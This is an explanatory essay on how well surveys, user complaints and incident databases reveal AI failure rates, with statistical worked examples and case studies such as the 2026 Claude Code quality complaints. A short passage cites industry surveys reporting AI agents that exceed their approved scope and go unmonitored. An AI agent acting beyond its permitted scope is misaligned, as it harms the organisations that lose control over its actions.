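If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, asking 1,000 people is equivalent to asking 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10, independent people. A correlation of 0.1 would arise if a tenth of the variance in people's errors came from something they shared, such as a news story. Averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one, so asking a million people would still be equivalent to asking only about 10.

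This does not conflict with the 3-point margin of error for a random sample of 1,000. That margin applies to estimates of what the population thinks, and a mistake that everyone shares is part of what the population thinks. The shared mistake makes the answers less informative only when someone uses them to estimate how well the AI works.

For a poll about AI, *r* is hard to estimate because measuring people's errors requires knowing the truth the poll is supposed to reveal. Researchers who have compared judges have often found strong agreement. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and in some studies of sports forecasting the figure reached 0.97. These are correlations between forecasts, not errors, so some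 of the agreement may have come from people being right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the problem in a panel of nine language models, using questions that 100 people had also answered. The models came from seven families but were worth only about two independent votes. In Clemen and Winkler's formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones at a correlation of about 0.44.

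A reader who doesn't know how correlated people's errors are may do better to rely on one good source. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that, when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation uses a single source and ignores the rest. Most decisions don't need such a cautious standard, but the result is still a reason to prefer one careful audit to many opinions of unknown origin.

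### Worry combines probability with severity

Concern questions have a further problem, which would remain even if every respondent were well informed and independent. People can reasonably worry about something they think unlikely, because it would be very bad if it happened. Risk managers often combine the two by multiplying them:

expected harm = probability of the harm × its severity

Suppose an assistant that drafts emails makes a mistake in 2% of uses, and each mistake costs £5 to fix, so the expected loss is 10p per use. Its developer then halves the failure rate to 1% but lets the assistant make payments, which raises the average cost of a mistake to £500 and the expected loss to £5 per use. Users would be right to worry more, even though the assistant has become more reliable. Anyone who inferred from their growing worry that failures had become more frequent would be wrong.

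Survey data also suggest that people separate risk from likelihood. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed 1,100 people in Germany statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Across the statements, average likelihood and average risk had a correlation of only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how positively people rated the statements.

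With only 71 statements, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a moderate positive one of about 0.37. Brauner and colleagues also let respondents decide what "high-risk" meant. Risk ratings and likelihood could therefore still be related, but the result does mean that nobody can infer a likelihood from a risk rating.

An expert's severity rating also doesn't show how probable the expert thinks a failure is, so a survey has to ask for the probability separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. AI with dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers or states both averaged 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second.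 The margins of error for these two probabilities overlap.

### When users know more than the developer

Lay opinion still has some value as evidence. Users see a system working on their own files, in conditions its developer may never have tested, and they have good reason not to rely on the developer's claims about how well it works. A recent case supports both points.

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained that it had started ignoring instructions, taking inappropriate shortcuts and making more mistakes on complex work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the company had lowered the default "effort", or amount of reasoning, because users had complained that the tool used too much computing. But the lower default could not explain the experience of a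 research manager at Microsoft, who had set the effort to maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy".

Nine days after Nolan's article, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company lowered the default effort on 4 March. From 26 March, a bug made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, a new instruction to keep answers short made the tool write worse code. Neither the company's tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first, partly because some staff were using a different version. Anthropic credited the solution to users who sent feedback through the tool or posted "specific, reproducible examples".

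Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three earlier bugs, in which the company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so users had evidence that the company lacked.

The users of Claude Code met most of the conditions for informative answers. They used the tool heavily, many were professional programmers who could recognise bad code, and they could often check whether the code worked. Their opinions were less independent, since many had read each other's complaints online. A poll of the general public would meet few of these conditions, so this case supports taking users' reports seriously, but not public opinion in general.

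Users were also better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Many suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making the model worse because it was short of computing power. They were partly right, since the company did lower the default effort on purpose. But it denied degrading its models to cope with demand, and the second change was a bug. An experience report can be good evidence that something is wrong even if the respondent is mistaken about the cause.

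Complaints also occur when nothing has changed. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". A rise in complaints was fairly probable even without a fault, so the number of complaints was weak evidence of one. A description that let an engineer reproduce the failure was much stronger evidence, because users could rarely give one if the tool were working. This episode became well known because the users turned out to be right. A wave of complaints that led to no fault would have attracted less attention, so the case can't show how often such complaints are correct.

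Distrust of the developer was reasonable too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's executives first attributed the problems to announced changes and only later acknowledged three engineering missteps. But distrust of a company is not alone evidence that its product fails. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), which discusses radiation, lists trust in the people who manage a technology among the factors that determine whether the public accepts its risks. A poll may therefore record distrust of a company as fear of its technology.

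A customer who distrusts a company's assurance about its tool can ignore it, but needs other evidence to conclude that the tool is unreliable. If the company would say that the tool was working normally with a probability of 0.95 when that was true and 0.9 when it was false, the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of the tool, which is small enough to ignore. A customer who started at even odds and ignores the statement is still at even odds.

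## Can a failure rate be worked out from people's reports?

The users who complained about Claude Code were right that it had got worse, but nobody could work out from their complaints how often it failed. A headline such as "most workers have seen AI make a mistake" gives a share of workers, but to turn that into a failure rate, a reader would also need to know how much the workers used the AI, how many of its failures they noticed and how many of their reports are true.

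### The effect of heavy use

Suppose a tool fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of one use without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* uses in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Everyone else has met at least one failure:

share of users who have met a failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tool that fails 1% of the time will have failed at least once for 87% of the people who have used it 200 times, while a tool that fails 5% of the time will have done so for only 64% of the people who have used it 20 times. A survey that asks people whether a tool has ever failed them can therefore make the more reliable tool look worse. This could easily happen in practice, since people tend to use a tool more when it works.

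If *S* is the share who have met a failure, solving the formula for the failure rate gives:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *S*)^(1/*n*)

When 87% of people report at least one failure, the failure rate is about 10% if each person used the tool 20 times, 1% if they used it 200 times and 0.1% if they used it 2,000 times. A headline that leaves out the number of uses is compatible with all of these rates.

Even knowing the average number of uses isn't enough to work out the failure rate. Suppose a tool fails 1% of the time, and half its users have used it 10 times and the other half 390 times. About 10% of the light users and 98% of the heavy users will have had a failure, or 54% of all users. The average number of uses is 200, and putting 54% and 200 into the formula gives a failure rate of 0.4%, less than half the true rate.

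Failures may also cluster instead of being independent. If 5% of users have a task that the tool always gets wrong, and it never fails for anyone else, the failure rate is 5% when everyone uses it equally often. But only 5% of users will ever experience a failure, however long they use the tool.

Asking whether someone has *ever* seen a failure also hides improvement, because anyone who has seen one will still truthfully answer "yes" after the tool gets better. With the tool that fails 5% of the time, 64% of people saw a failure within 20 uses. If its developer then cuts the failure rate to 1% and the same people use it another 50 times, the share who have ever seen a failure rises to 78%. Pollsters can avoid this by asking how many failures people saw and how many times they used the tool in a fixed period, much as NASA asked pilots about their flying hours as well as safety events.

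### Failures that nobody notices

People can report only the failures they notice. If *d* is the detection rate, the share of real failures that users notice, then each use produces a noticed failure with probability *d* × *p*. The formulas become:

share of users who have noticed a failure = 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

*p* = (1 − (1 − *S*)^(1/*n*)) / *d*

If 87% of people have noticed at least one failure in 200 uses each, the failure rate is 1% if they notice every failure and 2% if they notice only half.

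Researchers can measure *d* by planting errors and counting how many of them people find. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief, such as a one-week deadline for installing a smart lock. People who received their answers straight away later said they had noticed the error in 50% of the faulty answers, but they named it in a written request for changes in 38%. When the assistant had first asked clarifying questions, the figures were 40% and 30%, though these drops could be due to chance.

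These people had everything they needed on the screen to find the errors, and 143 of the 180 had said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. Detection also depended on the kind of error. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement, but only one found an error that contradicted the assistant's own sources. If just 1 in 21 failures is detected, the 87% headline figure implies a failure rate of about 21%. The pilot is far too small to give a precise figure, but it suggests that *d* could be very low for factual errors.

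Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts reviewed the system's ratings and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% when the rating was off by 2 points and 55% when it was off by 4. A developer who removes large errors and leaves subtle ones may lower the detection rate along with the failure rate. Suppose an upgrade cuts failures from 4% to 3% of uses, while the share of failures that users notice falls from 50% to 20%. Noticed failures drop from 2% of uses to 0.6%, so complaints fall by 70% although failures fell by only a quarter.

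The same experts objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Zheng and colleagues' participants wrongly reported a violation in about 1% of answers. If users wrongly see a failure in even 1% of correct answers, 87% of people who have used a flawless tool 200 times will think it has failed at least once.

### When false reports outnumber true ones

The best-known dispute about false reports of rare events is over how often American civilians use a gun against a criminal attacker. *Defensive Gun Uses* gives estimates ranging from 108,000 times a year, based on the government's crime survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys. In a 1997 article, *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use*, the public health researcher David Hemenway argued that false reports could explain the higher figure.

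He argues that when an event is rare, far more people can falsely report it than can falsely deny it. Suppose that 1 adult in 1,000 used a gun in self-defence in the past year, and that a pollster questions 5,000 adults. Five of them are real users, and the other 4,995 could wrongly answer yes. If 1.3% of those 4,995 do so, the survey contains 65 false reports. Even if all five real users wrongly answer no, the result is 1.3%, which in the early 1990s corresponded to about 2.5 million American adults. *Defensive Gun Uses* draws on a separate national telephone survey to make the same point, that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if every real user conceals the event.

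Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose survey Hemenway was criticising, replied that he had not offered "a scintilla of credible supporting evidence" that false reports were an enormous problem. The objection has some force, because Hemenway's arithmetic proves that a small rate of false reporting would be enough to produce the high estimate, but not that respondents gave false reports at that rate.

Researchers have been able to check reports of other rare events. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, cite a national study of American adolescents in which 253 respondents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who met the respondents in person could confirm only two of these reports.

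Litman and colleagues also repeated a survey in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that 4% of Americans drank or gargled diluted bleach to ward off COVID-19. They used the same questions and sample supplier, but added trap questions and other checks, and asked people who reported a dangerous practice whether they had really done it. In two samples totalling 1,288 people, every report of swallowing a cleaning product came from someone who failed the checks. Some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which makes a tool for screening respondents, so they had an interest in the finding. But poison centre records also make the 4% hard to believe. It would mean roughly ten million adults, yet the centres received only about 3,100 more calls about disinfectants in the first three months of 2020 than in the same months a year earlier.

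Serious AI incidents are probably rare among ordinary workers too, so surveys that ask about them are open to the same error.

### Correcting for false reports

Epidemiologists face this problem whenever they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. They correct for it with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test picks up, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. The observed share adds the real cases picked up to the non-cases wrongly flagged:

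observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A survey question can be treated like a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity (the share of affected people who report an incident) and a specificity (the share of unaffected people who report none). Suppose 1% of 10,000 workers have had a serious AI incident, 90% of them report it, and 3% of the rest wrongly report one. The survey collects 90 true reports from the 100 affected workers and 297 false ones from the other 9,900. The published rate is 387 out of 10,000, or about 3.9%, and 77% of those reports are false. Correcting for the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.97 gives the true rate: (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%.

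The correction works only if the error rates are right, and for rare events the specificity matters most. If an analyst assumed that 2% of unaffected workers wrongly answered yes, instead of 3%, the corrected figure would be 2.1%. At 4%, it would be slightly below zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the assumed error rates can't be correct for that survey. If affected and unaffected people are equally likely to say yes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the formula's denominator is zero.

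Error rates therefore have to come from validation data, in which someone compares answers with the truth. Small validation studies leave large uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself.

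The corrected figure is uncertain even when the error rates are known exactly. In the example of serious AI incidents, a random sample of 1,000 workers would give a corrected figure of 1% with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 1% from zero.

Reporting errors also distort comparisons between tools. Suppose workers using a rival tool have twice the rate of serious incidents, 2% instead of 1%, and the same rates of reporting error. Their survey would show 4.7% against 3.9%, so the rival tool would look only about a fifth worse. The survey would still rank the tools correctly, but even the ranking can be wrong if one group is more inclined to give false reports, perhaps because it distrusts its employer.

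The same correction works for single uses. In the *EduPanel* study, the experts' sensitivity was 44% and their specificity 90%. If experts with those error rates objected to 12% of a new batch of ratings, the corrected estimate of the share that were wrong would be (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.44 + 0.90 − 1), or about 6%. Nearly four-fifths of their objections would be to correct ratings.

### What people forget and misdate

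Respondents who noticed a real failure may still answer wrongly because of memory. Some forget the failure, which lowers the count. People also sometimes remember an event as more recent than it was, which can raise the count if they wrongly place it in the period the question covers. Survey researchers call this forward telescoping.

Suppose 10% of workers had an AI incident this year and a different 10% had one last year. If a fifth of last year's group wrongly date their incident to "the past 12 months", the survey will show 12% instead of 10%. With AI, the misdated incidents may also involve a model the developer has since replaced. If a different 20% had an incident with last year's model, the same rate of misdating would raise this year's figure from 10% to 14% and hide much of the improvement.

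The National Research Council's *Measurement Problems in Criminal Justice Research* (2003) describes how the US government's crime survey limits reports of incidents that happened before the period it asks about. Interviewers return to the same people every six months, remind them of the incidents they reported last time and ask only about what has happened since. A first interview has no earlier one to mark the start of the period, so the survey discarded first-interview results until 2006. A one-off poll about AI has the same weakness, because every interview in it is a first interview.

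Forgetting can be a larger problem than misdating. *Investigating the effect of recall period on estimates of inpatient out-of-pocket expenditure*, a study in Vietnam, compared household members' memories of hospital admissions with records. Respondents did not recall 30% of the admissions. They placed 70% of those they did report in the correct month, and forward telescoping (remembering events as more recent than they were) was low for admissions in the previous eight months. A hospital stay is much more memorable than a wrong date in an AI summary, so people probably forget more than 30% of minor AI errors.

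An analyst can include forgetting in the detection rate. If people notice half of all failures and remember 70% of those when the pollster asks, *d* is 0.35. Reports caused by telescoping count as false, since someone whose only incident was 14 months ago should answer no to a question about the past year.

### A published survey, reworked

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. They asked employees how often they had "made mistakes in [their] work due to AI". Of these employees, 44% answered never, 25% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often. In the report's summary, the researchers combine the last two groups and state that over half of employees have made such mistakes.

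Gillespie and colleagues also asked how often employees use AI at work, which makes a rough calculation possible. 27% never did, 15% used it a few times a year, 15% every few months, 12% monthly, 14% weekly and 17% daily. Leave out those who never use it, and assume that the other answers mean 2, 4, 12, 50 and 250 occasions a year. Let *q* be the chance that one use leads to a mistake the employee later reports. The share of each group with no mistake is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the weighted average across the five groups has to equal the 44% who answered never. The value of *q* that achieves this depends on two things the question leaves open, the period it covers and the number of uses on each occasion:

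| Period covered | Uses per occasion | Reported mistakes per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 years | 1 | 2.8% |
| 1 year | 10 | 0.6% |
| 2 years | 10 | 0.3% |

The highest of the four estimates is nearly 20 times the lowest, and all four fit the published 56% equally well. False reports affect these estimates less. If a tenth of the employees who had made no such mistake said they had, the true share would be 51% instead of 56%, and the highest estimate would fall from 5.6% to 4%.

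The survey question is about employees' own mistakes, so none of these figures is the AI's failure rate. An AI error becomes a mistake in someone's work only if they miss it, and they can report it only if they find out later. If employees miss half the errors at first and eventually learn about half of those, they report a quarter of all the errors. The failure rate would then be four times the figures in the table, or about 1% to 22%. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that some of the mistakes may come from people misinterpreting the AI's output, which would lower the estimate.

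The question doesn't define a mistake or name a tool either. When employees were asked about the main AI tools they used for work, 73% chose general-purpose chatbots and similar tools, 45% chose voice assistants such as Siri, and 12% chose robots and other physical machines.

Publishing the answers separately for each level of use would at least let readers test the calculation. If AI fails in 5.6% of uses, about 11% of people who use it twice a year should report a mistake, and nearly all daily users should. If many daily users answered "never", either the rate per use is lower or the failures are concentrated among certain people and tasks.

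Surveys of organisations are even harder to convert into a failure rate, because the result depends on how many AI systems each organisation runs. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of these respondents, 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past 12 months. If each organisation ran 10 agents, this would imply that a given agent had about a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year. With 1,000 agents each, the chance would be about 0.1%.

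The respondents may not know which is closer. In the same survey, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. An earlier survey, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unapproved agents, and that only 16% of respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. Monitoring is also mostly periodic, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), so organisations probably miss some incidents.

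In the earlier survey, 47% of organisations reported a security incident involving an agent. In the later one, a few months afterwards, 65% reported an agent-related incident. Agents may have become more common or more troublesome in between, but "agent-related" is also a broader description, and the surveys questioned different people. Companies that sell security for AI agents paid for both surveys and helped to write the questionnaires. To turn either percentage into a failure rate, organisations would need to count all their agents and the tasks those agents perform, and use audits to estimate how many incidents they miss.

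## Does public worry follow recorded AI failures?

Many of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents did not know how many AI agents their own organisations ran, so they could not have supplied a failure rate. Public databases of AI incidents could be used instead to compare public worry with real failures. Worry matches those records only loosely, but the mismatch may come from gaps in the databases, which miss many failures and favour the ones that make the news. People also worry about things that no record of failures would contain, such as losing a job to an AI system that works.

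### How a failure gets into a database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that contributors compile largely from news stories. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A failure usually enters the database only if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and makes it public, and a contributor then submits the story. The database therefore rarely includes small errors, such as a wrong date in a meeting summary.

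The number of recorded incidents therefore depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot a billion times in a year, it causes one incident per million uses, and the database records 2% of those incidents. That makes 1,000 incidents and 20 records. The next year, use triples, the developer halves the incident rate, and growing press interest raises the recorded share to 4%. There are now 1,500 incidents and 60 records. The number of records has tripled, although each use is half as risky. Someone who knows only the number of records can't tell whether the risk rose or fell. Abraham and colleagues expect such counts to persuade people that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common.

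Press coverage also varies by subject. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 self-driving incidents with 565 media reports, an average of 7.5 each, and 296 deepfake incidents with 1,114 reports, an average of 3.8 each. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI.) Both averages leave out incidents that no journalist wrote about, which may be the majority.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the database, because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state's record had up to 22 collisions. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the state received at least one collision report every month. The correlation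 between the two series was 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the state's reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, expresses this as:

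(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement would score 1, and chance agreement scores 0.

Some of this disagreement would occur even if journalists picked collisions at random, because very small counts are noisy. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and the press covered a random 7% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation is even lower, but the two records also cover different incidents. The database includes some outside California, and others involving Teslas that a human driver was supposed to be supervising. Abraham and colleagues also say the comparison covers 85 months, although their dates span 74, which is a reason for some caution about their exact statistics. Even so, using the database to find the months with the most collisions would have been little better than guessing.

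Most kinds of AI have no equivalent of California's mileage reports. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes from the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given to eight popular tools on the software site GitHub. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the researchers dated the change to March 2022 after adjusting for the tools' popularity and for Google searches. Stars don't measure how often people use a tool, and the researchers acknowledge that their result describes patterns of reporting, not the risk per use.

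A close match between worry and the database would also be hard to interpret, because both depend on the news. If newspapers run many stories about deepfakes, readers worry about deepfakes and contributors submit deepfake incidents, whatever the true rate. The database can also influence news coverage. In 2026, a post on its blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues point out that the "study" was an informal blog post.

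### Failures people see and failures they miss

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, instead used incidents as material for survey questions. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, they wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many based on entries in incident databases. Each scenario illustrated one of 12 kinds of failure. They recruited 960 Americans in August 2025 and randomly assigned each person one scenario. About half read only what the user wanted, such as nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong, such as a recipe containing nuts, and rated how likely something similar was in the real world.

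When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27% of their answers described invented facts and 28% described output that was poor in some other way. Few mentioned malicious use or the misuse of people's data, although both are common in publicly reported incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that people know about the failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but often miss those that come from how a company designed the system or collected its data. This fits the idea of a detection rate, since users can check a recipe for nuts but can't see whether the developer had permission to use the text that the model learned from.

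The study is weaker evidence that people are unaware of these failures. Someone who is asked for one thing that could go wrong gives the first that comes to mind, and may know of others. Most scenarios also asked people to imagine themselves as the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have stopped them from thinking of the user as the wrongdoer. In addition, 93% of participants used generative AI. The few who didn't were more likely to mention misuse of data, so a sample closer to the general public might have mentioned it more often.

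When participants rated failures that the researchers described, the order changed, and they generally considered misuse by people more likely than errors by the chatbot. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays rated it very likely, while only one person gave that rating to a chatbot that responded to a summary request with gibberish. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may be the reason, since misuse was the most common kind of failure in their earlier analysis of reported incidents. Direct experience could also explain the essay result, because students do use chatbots to write essays and many people will have seen it happen. The groups were also small, with only about 20 people rating each version of each scenario.

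The likelihood question also leaves out the number of uses. It asks whether something similar is likely to happen in the real world. An error that occurs once in a million uses is almost certain to happen somewhere if people use the system a billion times, so a participant could correctly answer "very likely" about a very reliable chatbot.

Even specialists did not always agree on what had failed. Li and colleagues had four experts in responsible AI judge each of the 24 scenarios, and in three of them at least two experts rejected the researchers' explanation of the failure. If experts classify the same incident differently, a ranking of the most common failures in a database depends partly on who classified the incidents.

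### Where the public and experts agree

Another way to test public worry is to compare it with that of people who know more about AI. Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions in the summer and autumn of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
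| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |

The first row suggests that the public is far more worried about AI than the experts are, but the two groups are equally worried about inaccurate information and bias, the two concerns closest to reliability. The gap is wide on jobs and human connection, which people could lose even if AI worked perfectly. The 51% therefore doesn't show that the public sees AI failing more often than experts do.

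Later surveys support this reading. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, 64% feared job loss, which was the most common fear in every state. Dependence on AI for thinking came second, at 56%. Neither fear depends on AI making mistakes. Worry about jobs may even grow with confidence in the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This was true of both the American public and the staff of Anthropic, which ran the survey.

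In August 2026, that survey also asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future, with 39% of the public and 91% of staff expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

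The agreement between the public and staff about the present is weaker evidence than it looks. The public respondents came from an online opt-in panel and could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the work, reports that between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left them out of the percentages. The published comparison with staff therefore covers only the part of the public that felt able to answer. Counting the others would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%.

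The two groups could also agree and both be wrong, because nobody tested their answers against the systems. The question was about capability rather than reliability, and the two groups gave very different accounts of their own use. Among members of the public who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The two groups do different jobs, and staff may have better models and more practice, so both groups could be answering honestly. But the contrast shows that a shared view of what AI can do is weak evidence of how well it works in a particular job.

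Pew found that 51% of experts, but only 19% of the public, thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do. It should be possible to settle this disagreement because driving is unusual among the uses of AI. Its failures are visible, companies have to report many of them, and the miles driven are recorded.

### Comparing a death count with an opinion

Air travel is even better documented. An Australian survey of 933 people compared deaths in aviation with the risk from AI. Anyone can check the rate of fatal air accidents, because investigators record the accidents and airlines record the number of flights. The AI risk is based on expert opinion about events that mostly have not happened, so a ratio between the two can be no more reliable than those opinions.

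Those opinions can depend heavily on the answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the format changed. Compared with a 1 in 10 million risk of death on a single flight, the first estimate would make AI 500,000 times as dangerous, and the second would make it safer. Both comparisons would also be mismatched, because the extinction risk is spread over decades while the flight lasts a few hours.

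A survey like the Australian one can still show how safe people want AI to be, and aviation gives them a familiar standard for comparison. But nobody has measured how far AI falls short of that standard, so the survey can't be used to estimate the gap.

### Fear of self-driving cars

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% said yes (Fortune, 2017). In 2025, 61% said yes, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the vehicle, according to *AAA*, a news item from the radio station KQAK. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that the share who would trust one was up from 9% a year earlier.

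Over part of the same period, Abraham and colleagues divided the self-driving incidents in the database by the miles that companies reported to California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents hardly changed, but the cars drove more, so the rate fell by about 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or 0.28 a year. A trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant, so the data don't establish that the true rate fell.

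The incidents in that rate also come mainly from the news and include some outside California, while the miles come only from companies testing there. The rate would be more informative if it used the state's own collision reports, although those have limits too. Companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report, which makes self-driving cars look worse by comparison. But companies also choose where and when to test, and a car that avoids snow or fast roads will look better than a human driver who can't. A fair comparison needs to match the kind of road and the severity of the crash.

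Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. At a true rate of *p* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A self-driving fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Minor crashes are much more common, so their rate can be measured sooner, but a car that rarely has them might still handle the most dangerous situations badly.

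AAA's poll has its own limits as a judgment on safety, because for most of its history few respondents could have ridden in a self-driving car. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, which reported AAA's early 2019 poll, noted that the vehicles were not yet a reality for ordinary motorists. The fear also did not extend to all automation. In the 2017 poll, 59% wanted autonomous features in their next car, even though most were afraid of one that drove itself.

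A second AAA survey suggests that the trend depends on the question. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) used yearly probability samples of licensed drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation, and found that their comfort with fully automated taxis and private cars declined from 2019 to 2025. Over the same period, the share of respondents in the fear poll who were afraid fell from 71% to 61%. Both results may be right, since the surveys covered different people and measured different feelings. But a writer could cite an AAA survey to claim either that the public was warming to self-driving cars or that it was turning against them.

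In the foundation's survey, malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. Yet drivers came to trust partly automated systems more over the same years. These systems steer and control speed while a human supervises, but they can also malfunction, and the human has to notice when they do.

### Why one crash can outweigh millions of miles

Psychologists have studied for decades why people's fear of an event often doesn't match how frequently it happens. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether the letter K is more often the first or third letter of an English word. Most chose the first, because words beginning with K are easier to think of, although K is more common in third place. A fatal self-driving car crash comes to mind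 easily because the news covers it for days. Nobody reports the trips on which nothing happened, so people remember the crashes without a sense of how many trips were completed safely.

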